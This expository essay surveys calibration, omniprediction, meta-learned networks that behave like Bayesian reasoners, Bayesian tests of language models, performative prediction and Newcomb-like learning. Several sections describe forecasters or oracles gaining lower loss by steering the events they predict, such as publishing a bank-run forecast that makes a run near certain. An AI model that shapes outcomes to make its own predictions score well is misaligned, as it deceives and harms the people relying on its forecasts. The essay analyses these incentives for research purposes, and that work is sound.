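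Decision calibration limits a user's regret. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that if the forecasts satisfy the condition up to an error of $\varepsilon$, a user who trusts them can gain at most $2L|A|\varepsilon$ by any policy of replacing one action with another, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ bounds how strongly payoffs respond to the forecast. Users also gain almost nothing by acting on somebody else's loss instead of their own. Zhao and colleagues proved a version of this second guarantee for several labels and losses that are linear in the forecast, and *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends it to nonlinear ones. But the guarantee compares a user only with what they could have done with the same forecasts, and even the model that predicts 0.06 for everyone satisfies decision calibration perfectly.

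*Omniprediction*, which Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an outside standard. It starts from a set of losses and a class $H$ of competing rules. For every loss $\ell$ in the set, a user who acts on the forecasts $p(x)$ must do nearly as well as the rule in $H$ that is best for that particular loss:

$$\mathbf{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\big]\;\le\;\min_{h\in H}\mathbf{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon,$$

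where $k_\ell$ converts a forecast into the action with the lowest expected loss. If $H$ contains the rule "follow up the high-risk group", the forecasts must bring the hospital's cost down to about 0.65. Both Model 1 and the constant forecast fail this test.

Gopalan and colleagues showed that efficient omniprediction is possible for all convex losses. They used *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so this approach uses more data than necessary. A second approach treats training as a game against whichever loss is currently the worst. It needs less data but returns a complicated predictor that randomizes its forecasts. Gibbs and Tibshirani give a more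 direct algorithm that uses the structure of proper losses and doesn't randomize. Proper losses are enough because a single user's loss, once the user responds optimally to a forecast, is itself a proper loss.

Most of these results concern yes-or-no outcomes. With several labels, the known methods can need very large amounts of data. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) cites one that needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-(K+1)}$ examples for a broad set of losses, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $K$ grows with the number of labels. If $K$ is 10, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of examples needed by about 2,000. Finocchiaro and colleagues add that omniprediction results often assume very rich classes of models, which cannot run on small devices or in high-speed advertising auctions. A designer who has to use a small model and knows whose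 decisions it will inform may do better to train it on that user's loss function.

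## Networks trained on many small tasks that behave like Bayesian reasoners

Log loss rewards a forecaster for reporting the true probability of a single event. If engineers apply it to sequences from many different sources, the predictor with the lowest loss must also infer which source produced each sequence and update its forecasts exactly as Bayes' theorem prescribes, without anyone having to program the theorem in. This is the best reason to think that minimizing a loss can produce something like the rational agent of decision theory.

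In *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, the training program draws a new task for every short episode instead of using one task throughout. Suppose each task is to predict the tosses of a coin. At the start of an episode, the program draws the coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, uniformly between 0 and 1. It then tosses the coin several times. Before each toss, the network forecasts the result from the earlier ones, without ever receiving $\theta$. At the end of the episode, the program adds up the log losses and adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent.

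### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the predictor with the lowest expected loss. Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability that the program picks task $\theta$, and $P(\tau\mid\theta)$ the probability that this task produces the sequence $\tau$. Multiplying the network's forecasts for the successive steps gives the probability $\pi(\tau)$ that it assigns to the whole sequence. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the total log loss is $-\ln\pi(\tau)$, and its average over tasks and sequences is

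$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\ln\pi(\tau)=-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\pi(\tau),$$

where $P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau\mid\theta)$. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of a forecast with many possible labels, except that each label is now a whole sequence. It is lowest when $\pi(\tau)=P(\tau)$. The forecast for each step must then be

$$\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}),$$

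where $x_t$ is the next observation and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the earlier ones. This is the *posterior predictive* distribution. It averages the forecasts that would be right for the various tasks, and weights each by the probability of that task given what has happened so far.

With coins, the sum becomes an integral. After three heads and one tail, the weight of $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, so the probability of another head is

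$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^4(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac46.$$

In general the forecast is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two.

Counting gives the same figure. In 60,000 episodes, about 3,000 begin with three heads followed by a tail, and in about 2,000 of those the fifth toss is heads. Any forecast other than two thirds at that point has a higher average log loss over the 3,000 episodes. The network can therefore arrive at the Bayesian answer without representing $\theta$, because coins that favour heads are overrepresented among the episodes that start this way.

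The prior is the distribution from which the designer draws the training tasks. Suppose the designer favours coins that usually land tails, with a density of $5(1-\theta)^4$, so that the average probability of heads is 1/6. After the same four tosses, the best forecast is then 4/10 instead of 4/6. Each forecast is best for the coins drawn from its own prior and may be poor for others. If heads and tails strictly alternate for eight tosses, most people would notice the pattern, but the predictor for the uniform prior still forecasts one half because the tosses of each training coin were independent.

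According to Ortega and colleagues, the result holds only if the network can represent the best predictor, has enough memory for the relevant part of the past, and finds that predictor in training. For sequences longer than those in training, the forecasts depend on how the network happens to generalize.

### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

A *recurrent network* has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates after each observation. For coin tosses, an ideal memory needs only the counts of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on episodes of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid much like the one formed by plotting the two counts against each other.

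Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory more thoroughly in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks whose exact Bayesian solutions are known. In ten of them, the network predicted coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice, numbers drawn from bell curves, or exponentially distributed waiting times. In the other four, called *bandit* tasks after slot machines, the network repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payouts and was rewarded during training for its total payout.

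At every pull, a Bayes-optimal bandit player considers both the chance of a payout and how useful the result will be for later choices. Suppose one lever has paid out once in two pulls, the other is untried, and every payout probability was equally likely at the start for each lever. Both now have a one-half chance of paying out on the next pull. But with two pulls left, a player who starts with the untried lever can expect 1.083 payouts, while one who starts with the familiar lever can expect only 1.05. The untried lever offers more useful information because a success would raise its estimated payout probability to 2/3, compared with 3/5 for the familiar lever.

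Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, in episodes of 20 steps, and compared them with the exact Bayesian solution on 500 episodes. For prediction tasks they summed the differences between the networks' forecasts and the Bayesian ones, and for bandit tasks they compared the rewards. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian solution. The ten runs differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour, which also carried over to episodes of 30 steps. Networks that received only the last few observations did much worse, as one would expect if the solution requires remembering the whole episode.

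Two machines can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also adapted a test from computer science. A machine M *simulates* a machine N if every state of N can be translated into a state of M so that both machines then pass through corresponding states and give the same outputs. The Bayesian solution's states are its running counts or averages. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small separate network on 500 episodes to do this translation and tested it on another 500.

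Mikulik and colleagues found that the Bayesian solution simulated the trained networks well. When they translated a network's memory into counts and computed the Bayesian output from them, the result was almost the same as the network's own output. They also constructed a memory state from the counts, placed it in the network and let the network compute an output, which was sometimes noticeably wrong. They suspect that the networks reach different memory states after histories that are equivalent for a Bayesian, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, so that no single memory state stands for "two heads and one tail".

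The successful translation shows that the network's memory contains the information a Bayesian would need, but not that the network computes with the counts themselves. In many cases, especially in the bandit tasks, the translator recovered the Bayesian states about as accurately from an untrained network. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send every history to a different memory state, and a translator can extract the counts from that state much as a reader could from a transcript. Training mainly changes the outputs, which become the ones a Bayesian would give.

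The bandit comparison also can't show whether a network considers future pulls when it chooses a lever. Mikulik and colleagues implemented the exact Bayesian player with *Gittins indices*, which rank levers by their past records and can be calculated in advance. This player looks up the indices instead of simulating future pulls. A network could therefore match it in every state and output and still have learned only which lever to choose for a given set of records.

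### Language models and coin tosses

The theory might also apply to large language models. Engineers first train them with log loss to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. These documents differ in author, subject and purpose, so each can count as a separate task. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer from its opening what kind of document it is.

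Ortega and colleagues point out that meta-learning can arise even from one continuous stream of data. A system with limited memory eventually returns to the same memory state repeatedly, and the stretches of data between these returns act as separate episodes. Nobody chooses the prior in this case. They warn that a designer can't easily control what such a system learns to do, and that undesirable behaviour arising in this way is an open problem in AI safety.

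Language models adapt to examples in their prompts without changing their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reviews attempts to explain this as implicit Bayesian inference about which task the examples illustrate. It reports that transformers, the type of network used in language models, can approximate Bayesian inference when trained to do so. The results for general-purpose models are less consistent.

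One way to test a model is to let it continue a sequence by itself. After three heads and a tail, the Bayesian coin predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3. Suppose it generates the fifth toss from this forecast. With probability 2/3 the toss is heads and the next forecast is 5/7, and with probability 1/3 it is tails and the next forecast is 4/7. The average of the next forecasts is (2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3, the same as the current forecast, which is called the *martingale property*. Generated tosses contain no information about the coin, so on average they should not change the forecast.

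Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to older models, including Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT up to GPT-4. They gave the models 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. When the models generated another 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Deviations were more frequent when the models generated 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

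Falck and colleagues also examined how quickly uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. They tried to make the test fair by keeping the generated sequences short and removing outliers, since a small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long sequence. Uncertainty still shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but acknowledge that their datasets are small and artificial.

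Their conclusion is correct for a Bayesian who believes that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, but that assumption may not suit a language model. Many written sequences of coin tosses come from people who avoid long runs when they try to be random, and a good predictor of documents should allow for that. In a thin sense, a language model always updates a prior over texts, because it assigns a probability to every possible text and each forecast is a conditional probability from that distribution. The test shows that the models do not reason as though they were estimating a fixed bias. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that this matters because, when forecasts have the martingale property, one can define a hidden quantity about which the model is implicitly uncertain, even if nobody put such a quantity into the model. Without the property, it is less clear what "the model's belief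 about the coin" would refer to.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. It found that language models often start with a biased prior about a coin but then broadly follow Bayesian updates as they see more tosses. Most of the deviations came from the poor prior. Tosses shown in the prompt also had more influence than explicit statements about the coin's bias. The two studies are compatible, because a model can respond sensibly to real tosses and still drift when it has to continue for a long time from tosses it generated itself. The theory also roughly predicts a poor prior with reasonable updates for a system whose training tasks were documents rather than coins.

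### When models write out the calculation

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models and separated the forecasts a model gives immediately from those it gives after written reasoning. In one environment, the model played Twenty Questions about animals. In the other, it had to identify an invented protein from the results of experiments. The protein task had eight kinds of protein and six experiments, and the prompt stated the prior and all the relevant probabilities, so an exact Bayesian answer existed.

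When models answered immediately, the probability they gave to the true answer ended up on average more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. With written reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answers in the simpler protein problems, and one, Gemma 4 31B, matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The models set up Bayes' theorem correctly, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues could only compare a model's conclusions with its own judgments about individual answers. By that measure, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

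A harder version of the protein problem cannot be solved with a formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but without tools it either reported results from simulations it had not run or used overly crude approximations. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and performed as well as the Bayesian agent.

Training shaped the recurrent networks so that their forecasts agree with Bayes' theorem, whereas these language models apply the theorem step by step, as a statistics student would. The written calculation lists hypotheses and probabilities, so it comes much closer to the mechanism sense of agency, at least for beliefs. But it doesn't show that the same beliefs guide the model at other times. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events. For almost every combination of model and rule of probability, answers from separate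 conversations broke the rule in more than half of the cases, so that a bettor could have made a guaranteed profit from them. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did so in 10% of cases and Gemma's in only one of 30. The models seem able to keep their probabilities consistent when the conversation includes their earlier answers, but they don't seem to carry one stable set of probabilities from conversation to conversation.

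### What reaching many goals requires

A decision-theoretic agent must represent the consequences of its actions as well as calculate probabilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether a system that can achieve many goals must have learned a model of those consequences, whatever its design.

They consider environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent receives a goal and acts. For every goal of this kind, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then recover each transition probability $p$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

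$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 for 11 subgoals and about 0.07 for 101.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might push a stiff door that opens with an unknown probability. The robot must commit either to opening the door at least seven times in ten attempts or to failing at least four times. A competent robot chooses the first goal only if the door opens fairly often. An observer can narrow down the probability without touching the door by varying the numbers and watching the robot's choices.

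The argument fails for agents that only need to achieve something with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. A digit classifier or a factory gate can therefore work without a model of what happens afterwards.

In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, the probabilities could be recovered with a low average error from agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. The error fell as the agents mastered longer goals. The theorem may therefore be useful for agents that don't strictly satisfy its assumptions, but it doesn't cover partly hidden environments, which include most real ones.

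The result supports one component of the mechanism sense, though less directly than the title of the paper suggests. It shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. An onlooker could extract the probabilities from the table, even though looking up an action involves no comparison of outcomes. Such a table would be impossibly large for any interesting environment, so a real system that reaches many distant goals probably uses a more compact method. This is a plausible conjecture, but confirming it would require looking inside the networks.

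### Does admissibility make a network Bayesian?

A more general argument would make most of these experiments unnecessary. By the complete class theorem, every admissible rule in a finite problem is a Bayes rule for some prior. Good training removes avoidable losses, so a well-trained network should be admissible and must therefore be a Bayesian agent.

*Complete Class*, Abram Demski's 2018 defence of the complete class theorem as a foundation for decision theory, gives the argument some of its appeal. Demski also sketches how to avoid assuming the independence axiom. If coin tosses count as part of the state of the world, violating independence leads to an avoidable loss.

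This is persuasive as advice to a person. But it doesn't follow that a network trained by gradient descent has already removed every avoidable loss, and there is a simple way to find networks that haven't.

A predictor of coin tosses might forecast heads with probability 0.5 after heads-heads-tails and 0.7 after heads-tails-heads, although the two histories are equally likely for every coin. If it forecast 0.6 after both, its average log loss would fall from 0.525 to 0.511 when the next toss is heads, and from 0.949 to 0.916 when it is tails. It would do better for every coin except one that always lands the same way, which can produce neither history. So a predictor whose forecasts depend on the order of the tosses is inadmissible, and no prior over coins makes it a Bayes rule. According to Filbry and colleagues, earlier researchers found that language models weigh evidence by its position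 in the prompt, and that their forecasts are Bayesian only on average over different orders. For coins, at least, such models do not satisfy the argument's premise.

The predictor might be admissible in a wider set of possible worlds, where the order could carry information. But then whether the network is Bayesian depends on which worlds the observer decides to list, and the prior becomes part of the observer's description. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about representation theorems such as Savage's, which derive beliefs and utilities from choices. It may be possible to fit both to a policy that acts completely at random, and this would not show that the policy had learned anything about the world.

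Numbers that change according to Bayes' rule need not be beliefs. The proof of the theorem also yields weights for people who have to compromise, and Demski describes a result by Andrew Critch about groups whose members disagree about the facts. If such a group adopts every available change that would benefit some members and harm none, as each member judges it, the members' weights must follow Bayes' rule as observations come in. These weights measure each member's share of control, so members who predicted the observations well gain influence.

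The case for a Bayesian description is stronger for the meta-trained networks than in the general argument, because here the description makes predictions that could have failed. Mikulik and colleagues set the prior when they chose the tasks, rather than fitting one to the networks' behaviour afterwards. They calculated from that prior what the networks should do, and found that the networks did it.

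Demski takes the loss to encode the agent's preferences, which makes sense for a person deciding what to do. In meta-learning, however, the log loss is a formula in the training program, and neither the theorem nor the experiments show that the network has a loss of its own. The trained coin predictor needs only the earlier tosses, and it will produce the same forecasts even if nobody calculates its score again.

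A predictor also has no outcomes to choose between. Wald's theory counts a forecast as an action, so the coin predictor is formally a decision rule. But its forecast of 4/6 doesn't affect the toss, and its training doesn't distinguish preferring heads from expecting them. To turn the forecast into a choice, someone has to list the options and say how good each result would be, as the hospital did when it set a threshold for follow-up.

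### The kind of agent the experiments support

The recurrent networks are agents in the as-if sense, for tasks drawn from the same source as their training tasks and for episodes of 20 to 30 steps. Within that range, the description correctly predicts a network's forecast, or gives a lever as good as the one the network chooses, even for histories the network has never seen. It would be risky to rely on the description for a coin whose flips depend on earlier flips, or for an episode of a thousand steps. Mikulik and colleagues say that their conclusions hold when the network can implement the best policy and training converges to it, and that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

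The evidence for the mechanism sense covers beliefs better than values. The networks' memories contain enough information to reconstruct what a Bayesian would believe. One could test whether a bandit player also weighs outcomes by their value by announcing, halfway through an episode, that the left lever's payouts now count double. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues had no input for such an announcement, so their behavior would not have changed. A language model can read the announcement and might well work out the consequences in writing, but it would then be using values from the prompt, not the log loss from its training.

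None of these experiments tests the same-objective sense. Mikulik and colleagues scored their networks on the same forecasts and rewards they had used in training, so in these tests a network that pursued a low loss would behave just like one that had only learned habits that produce a low loss.

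## Predictors and learners whose choices change the data

Many forecasts affect the events they are about. A bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Vapnik's assumption of a fixed distribution rules out such cases. Economists had noticed the problem much earlier. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to studies of economic forecasting, the first of which Morgenstern published in 1928.

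Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, from which the bank example comes, extend risk minimization to forecasts of this kind, which they call *performative*. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with weights $\theta$. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the cases it helps to bring about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbf{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

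The weights appear twice in this formula because they affect both the model's answers and the cases it will face. Changing them can therefore lower the risk by improving the answers or by making the cases easier.

"Minimizing the loss" can now mean two things. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the distribution that this model produces.

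### One loss, two best forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast $p$ that an event will happen, and its readers' reactions make the true probability $q=0.2+0.5p$. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected loss is

$$q(1-q)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first part measures how uncertain the event is, and the second how far the forecast is from the true probability.

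| Forecast | True probability | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.8, the event happens in 60% of cases. A program that minimizes the average loss on these records will change the forecast to 0.6, after which the event happens in 50% of cases. The next forecasts are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425. Each round halves the distance to the stable forecast of 0.4, at which the event happens in 40% of cases and retraining changes nothing. The expected loss there is 0.24.

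Substituting for $q$ gives an expected loss of $0.2+0.1p$, which rises with the forecast, so the optimal forecast is 0. This forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but it also lowers the event's probability from 0.4 to 0.2, which reduces the outcome's variance by 0.08. Squared error is a proper loss, so an honest forecast would minimize the expected loss if the forecast had no influence. Log loss is also proper, and with the same readers it is lowest at a forecast of about 0.18, when the true probability is 0.29.

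Only the forecast of 0 resembles the choice of an agent trying to influence the world. Finding it requires comparing the outcomes that follow different forecasts and choosing the forecast that scores best on the outcomes it leads to. Retraining involves no such comparison. Each round fits the recorded outcomes as given, so the process would arrive at 0.4 whether that made the event more or less predictable.

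The difference matters more when several forecasts would be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, so the probability of a run is

$$p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

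A published forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 matches the resulting probability of a bank run. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any starting point above it. Under squared loss, however, a system that minimized performative risk would publish a forecast of 1, announcing that a run is certain. A run would then happen with probability 0.946, and the expected loss would be 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best of the low forecasts.

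### Stable does not mean good, or even attainable

Retraining doesn't always converge. If a forecast of $p$ made the actual probability $1-p$, as might happen with traffic jams that drivers avoid once they hear of them, retraining from 0.8 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if the distribution responds only mildly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, emphasizes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

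Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose residents build flood barriers whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, which reduces the chance of a flood from 0.9 to 0.1. Any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, because the chance falls to 0.1, and any lower forecast is too low, because the chance stays at 0.9. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts for such cases. Here the forecaster could report a 0.9 chance of a flood if the residents do nothing and a 0.1 chance if they build.

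Performative effects also make models harder to test. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on a model's future errors when its predictions change the sample, the population or both. In the worst case, the people in the sample, such as an app's existing users, fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. The model then looks accurate when its makers test it on the sample, but it predicts poorly for the wider population.

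Researchers disagree about which solution to aim for. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for minimizing performative risk directly. They treat this risk as the loss the decision maker suffers. That makes sense for a lender who counts losses in money, because preventing defaults saves the lender money. It makes less sense for the newspaper, because its squared error measures a discrepancy, like Vapnik's loss, and readers don't benefit from a bank run becoming easier to predict.

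### How the training method selects a forecast

One proposal for safe AI is an *oracle*, a system that only makes forecasts and does not pursue goals. Demski raised a doubt about this proposal in an October 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which a company builds a machine solely to forecast accurately and the machine ends up interfering with the world. The online forum LessWrong lists the story on its glossary page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, among readings on predictions that become more likely to come true because someone makes them.

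Whether training for accuracy would have this effect depends on the kind of training. The slope of the newspaper's expected loss is

$$2(p-q)+\frac{dq}{dp}(1-2p).$$

The first term is the effect of moving the forecast while the outcomes stay fixed, and the second is the effect of the forecast on the outcomes. Gradient descent on recorded examples uses only the first term, because adjusting the weights doesn't change the records. That term is zero at 0.4, so training stops there. The two terms always add up to 0.1, so a method that used both would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 0.

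In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested how training methods behave in such situations. In their simplest test, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other exactly zero on the next step, so the learner can get a lower loss later by making a worse guess now. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

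Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the size of the training steps. The loss was the same as before, but in large populations the learners often guessed above 0.5. Each learner consisted of two adjustable numbers, so it could not have represented the future or planned to change it. The high guesses resulted from the selection procedure, which kept copying learners whose earlier guesses had made the later numbers predictable.

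The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more on the current turn but lowers the next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per turn, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the basic training method to count only the immediate reward, and it produced learners that defect. Population-based training often produced cooperators. So did another outer procedure that adjusted the learners according to their total reward over several turns, but not when it counted the reward from only one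 turn.

Population-based training favoured cooperation even when it compared learners after every turn. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards at the time of comparison. To prevent this, they rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's move goes to another. This brought behaviour in both tests close to that of the basic method, except for some cooperation in small populations with very frequent comparisons.

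The remedy failed in a simulated news service where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The experiment shows that the training method can strengthen this drift, but not how common the drift is in real services, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation. A company that trains recommenders by gradient descent and then keeps whichever version does best with live users is also using a selection procedure, perhaps without thinking of it as training.

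### Can a better loss keep the forecaster honest?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the training method does respond to the effect of forecasts, changing the loss can restore honesty only in a limited sense. For any smooth, strictly proper loss and readers whose reactions vary in a sufficiently random way, an optimal forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is accurate with probability zero. In simulations with five outcomes and squared loss, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

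If a designer knows a limit on how much a forecast can influence a yes-or-no event, they can construct a proper loss whose optimal forecasts are as accurate as desired. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalty for a given error must then vary between probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A system trained on such a loss might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy for every way the world might respond to the forecast.

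Changing the procedure is more effective. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend holding the distribution of outcomes fixed while choosing the forecast, and only then observing how the forecast changed it. Repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent both work this way, and under suitable conditions both lead to accurate forecasts. Prediction markets come close to accuracy if each trader has little influence on the price. When several forecasts would be accurate, the starting point and other accidents determine which one emerges, so the procedure doesn't favor the bank run for being predictable. It can still end in a bank run, with a forecast of 0.9 that is accurate but harmful, and in that case the newspaper would have done better to start with a low forecast.

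Other remedies collect different information or score forecasters against each other. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), several predictors compete for a fixed total score. A predictor that makes an event easier to predict gains no advantage, because its rivals benefit too.

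Gradient descent on records may also be a weaker safeguard than the newspaper example suggests. *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that a network could learn to search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score, so that the network would compare consequences even though the training program never did. A forum post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds that the network might not need a detailed model of itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because a general belief that very accurate predictors exist could be enough. Both arguments are about what could happen, and the learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests were too simple to provide evidence either way.

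### Newcomb's problem

The newspaper's forecast influences events causally, because people read it and react. In other cases the environment responds to a prediction of what the chooser will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted you would take only that box.

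*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts two seemingly valid arguments that Nozick found. The first is that people who take one box almost always find the million, so you should take one. The second is that the contents no longer depend on what you do, and taking both boxes adds \$1,000 either way, so you should take both.

*Evidential decision theory* follows the first argument and treats the action as evidence about the state of the world. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both. *Causal decision theory* follows the second argument and counts only what the action causes. The expected payoff is then \$1,000 higher for taking both boxes, whatever probability you give to the million being there.

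If the contents of the opaque box are the state in Wald's sense, taking both boxes is uniformly better. But Wald's comparison assumes that the state is the same whichever rule the chooser follows, and here the state depends on a prediction of that rule. Both theories use the same dollar amounts but weight them by different probabilities, so a designer who writes down a loss has not yet chosen between the theories.

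Retraining matches neither theory. A causal decision theorist who knew how readers react would also forecast 0, because publishing the forecast causes the change. Retraining doesn't account for this influence, so it arrives at the forecast that would be best if readers' reactions were already fixed.

### Learners that settle only on ratifiable policies

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study how standard reinforcement learners behave when rewards depend on the whole policy as well as on the action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car prevents accidents on any given day by driving carefully. But other drivers who learn that these cars are always careful may cut in front of them, so a policy of constant care loses some of its benefits.

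They study *value-based* learners. Such a learner keeps an estimate of the average reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let $x$ be the probability with which the policy takes one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability $x$ and is otherwise empty, and taking both boxes adds 5. One box then pays $10x$ on average and both boxes pay $5+10x$. The average reward of the whole policy is

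$$x\cdot 10x+(1-x)(5+10x)=5+5x,$$

so the best policy always takes one box and gets 10.

A value-based learner cannot stick to taking one box if it keeps exploring. While it takes one box 95% of the time, taking one box yields an average reward of 9.5 and taking both yields 14.5. As its estimates come to reflect this difference, the learner takes both boxes more often. This lowers the average reward for both actions, but the gap of 5 remains. The learner ends up always taking both boxes, for a reward of 5.

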